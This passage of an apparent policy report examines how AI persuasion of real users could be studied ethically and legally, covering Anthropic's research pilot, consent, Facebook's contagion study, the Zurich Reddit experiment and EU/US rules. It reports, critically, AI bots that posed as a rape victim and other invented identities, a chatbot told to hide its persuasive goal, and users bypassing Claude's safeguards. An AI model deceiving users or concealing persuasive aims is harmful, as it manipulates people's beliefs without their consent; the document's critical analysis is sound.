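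Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the terms on which outside groups did this research. Anthropic chose research groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the analysis. It could review their work only to check accuracy and to protect users' privacy, its own confidential information and its safeguards against misuse. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic staff read the description of each group of conversations before releasing it. They altered or removed descriptions covering between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study, mostly because those descriptions explained how users had got around safeguards. A team at Anthropic had the final say on what to share. A privacy lab at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed.

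These are fairly generous terms, but no group studied persuasion. The same system could help measure how often real users receive one-sided answers, which sock puppets can't do. Claude would be judging its own answers, though, and Anthropic warns that the tool tends to overstate problems. If a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, not the automatically formed groups, to estimate how common a harm is. It had checked how accurately the tool identifies the topics of conversations, but not how accurately it judges Claude's behavior.

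The pilot also analyzed usage without randomizing anyone. METR came closest to comparing model variants, because its sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model. But people using Claude Code after a release may differ from those using it before, and may bring different tasks. Each study drew a new sample of conversations, so researchers couldn't follow the same users over time. They also didn't ask users what they believed.

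To run an experiment on beliefs, Anthropic would have to add random assignment and surveys. Outside researchers could receive averages for each group without seeing any conversations. That would solve much of the privacy problem but leave the problem of consent unsolved.

### Why consent changes the result

Telling people exactly what an experiment involves can remove much of the effect it is meant to measure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that promoted a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who received no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue for and the order to hide its goal.

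The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of every group knew afterward that they had been talking to an AI. Learning that the chatbot was meant to persuade them was what mattered.

A vaguer consent form, like the one in the eight-week test, probably does less damage, but users of a secretly slanted assistant would get no warning.

Not telling people about the experiment gives a more realistic result, but it uses them without their permission, and here the researchers would be trying to change their political opinions. A small average effect doesn't remove the objection, because people may reasonably mind being in such an experiment even if their views don't change.

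### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

The best-known dispute over this began with *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), which tested whether seeing fewer emotional posts changed what people wrote. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. In one experiment it hid some posts containing positive words, and in the other it hid some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Each experiment had its own control group, for whom Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

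When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Each effect was about 0.02 SD. By the simple formula, detecting an effect that small takes about 39,000 people per group. Facebook had about 155,000 people who posted that week in each group, and it recruited none of them. The study shows how easily a company can detect small effects, although the words people post are an uncertain guide to how they feel.

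Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the enormous outcry that followed Facebook's experiment. Critics objected mainly that users had consented only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Kramer and colleagues had argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

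In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the American rules on research with human subjects. But Verma was concerned that the study might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

The same gap applies to AI companies. They can compare versions of an assistant on millions of users without asking for their consent, while a university researcher who wants to survey those users about immigration normally needs an ethics review. Facebook attracted criticism because it published its experiment, which gives companies a reason to keep running such experiments but stop disclosing them.

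### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They told neither the users nor the volunteer moderators. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers created 34 accounts, 21 of which soon had their posts hidden from other users, and the moderators counted about 1,700 comments. The archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532.

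*How Far Did They Go?* explains that the system wrote 16 possible replies to each post and a language model picked the one to publish. Some replies used another model's guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's past posts. The instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In 43% of the archived comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

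The researchers argued that they had to keep users unaware. They said that people who consent to an experiment know someone may be trying to persuade them, but real manipulators give no warning. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they also said they had checked every comment by hand for harm. The researchers could also point out that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views.

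The point about realism is a good one, and the results on disclosure support it, but it justifies at most hiding that the comments came from an AI, not inventing a rape. The forum's users also hadn't asked to argue with a machine that had analyzed their past posts. The moderators said they would have refused permission, which is a reason to run the study elsewhere rather than to avoid asking.

The university's ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told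 the forum on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

The university at first defended publication, saying the study offered important insights and posed little risk. The researchers then decided not to publish, so they had deceived people without producing a finished study.

### Less deceptive designs

Researchers can ask people to join a study without telling them everything about it. Everyone in the contest between AI and human persuaders had agreed to take part in research, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. An AI company could similarly invite users to join a study in which some of them get a different version of the assistant, and promise to explain the difference at the end. It would learn only about people who accept such invitations, though a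 company with 100 million users could invite many.

Researchers can also explain everything to participants afterward, which is called debriefing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned participants that the study might include inaccurate information, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving.

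Correcting participants afterward works for a single session, but the effects of an eight-week test are harder to undo. By the time the correction arrives, people may have voted or repeated the argument to friends, and those who quit early may never read it. The correction also makes it impossible to measure how long the effect would have lasted without it. If the test concerns an election, the correction has to come before voting starts, even if that means losing the later surveys.

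A company could avoid adding any slant by testing only variants that remove it. Suppose an audit finds that an assistant leaves out the best arguments against rent caps. The company could correct this for a random half of its users and compare their views with the other half's a month later. Nobody would get a worse assistant than before. But as with the feed experiments on Facebook, finding no difference would not show the slant had been harmless, unless the company ran the test on new users. The company would also knowingly leave the slant in place for half of the users, which becomes harder to defend the longer the test lasts.

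Researchers also need consent for tests that only remove something. The public objected when Facebook hid posts, even though people could still find all of them on their friends' pages.

Testing an ordinary update is probably the easiest case to defend. The company believes both versions are acceptable, and every user would get one or the other without the experiment. The experiment mainly adds an optional survey and a delay before some users get the new version. A short public notice that the company runs such tests, with a way to opt out, would partly answer the objection to Facebook's study without telling anyone which version they had.

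### What outsiders may legally do

Researchers who create fake accounts usually break a company's terms of service. In 2014, Christian Sandvig worried that this might also be a crime in the United States, and he later joined other researchers in suing the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They included academics who wanted to use invented profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington ruled that merely violating a website's terms of service is not a crime under that law.

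Morosini and colleagues read the case too broadly when they cite it as allowing researchers to violate platforms' terms. The ruling concerned criminal law, and other courts do not have to follow it. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly. It held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. It did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off-limits. Auditing an assistant through ordinary accounts therefore carries fairly low criminal risk, but researchers who work around a block face more risk.

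In the European Union, researchers have a right to some data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to face these duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

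Article 40(4) will let researchers vetted by national regulators request internal data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. The Commission's detailed rules from 2025 mention A/B test results as an example of such data. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, and researchers do not need vetting to request it. Neither provision lets researchers make OpenAI run a new experiment.

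It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. They argue that the rest of the chatbot could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers might get data about an answer on rent caps only if ChatGPT searched the web to produce it. The August decision did not cover Claude or Gemini's chatbot.

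### Does any rule require persuasion tests?

None of the main European rules clearly requires a company to measure whether its live assistant changes what users believe. Article 34 of the DSA comes fairly close, because OpenAI will have to assess risks to civic debate and elections from ChatGPT's search function, and independent auditors will check its compliance. But the article does not prescribe a method, so OpenAI could rely on an answer audit or on expert opinion.

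The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of persuasion without requiring tests for them. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior and impair their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover an assistant that told users lies about a candidate, but probably not one that moved opinion by 0.034 SD with true, one-sided answers about basic income. Article 50, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It does not require them to reveal an intent to persuade, which is the disclosure that reduced persuasion in the British experiment.

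Since the same date, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. Under Article 92 it can appoint independent experts, demand access through an API or to the source code, and fine companies that refuse. With that access, it could run a much better audit than outsiders can, for example by comparing a model's answers with and without the company's hidden instructions. But the power only covers inspecting models, and companies are not required to survey their users.

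The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to a testing requirement. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including persuasion aimed at large populations, in their most advanced models. They can do this before release with paid participants or simulated users, but such tests would show only how persuasive the model can be, not whether the assistant is persuading the people who use it.

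In the United States, the commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step is a persuasion test, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could still include one.
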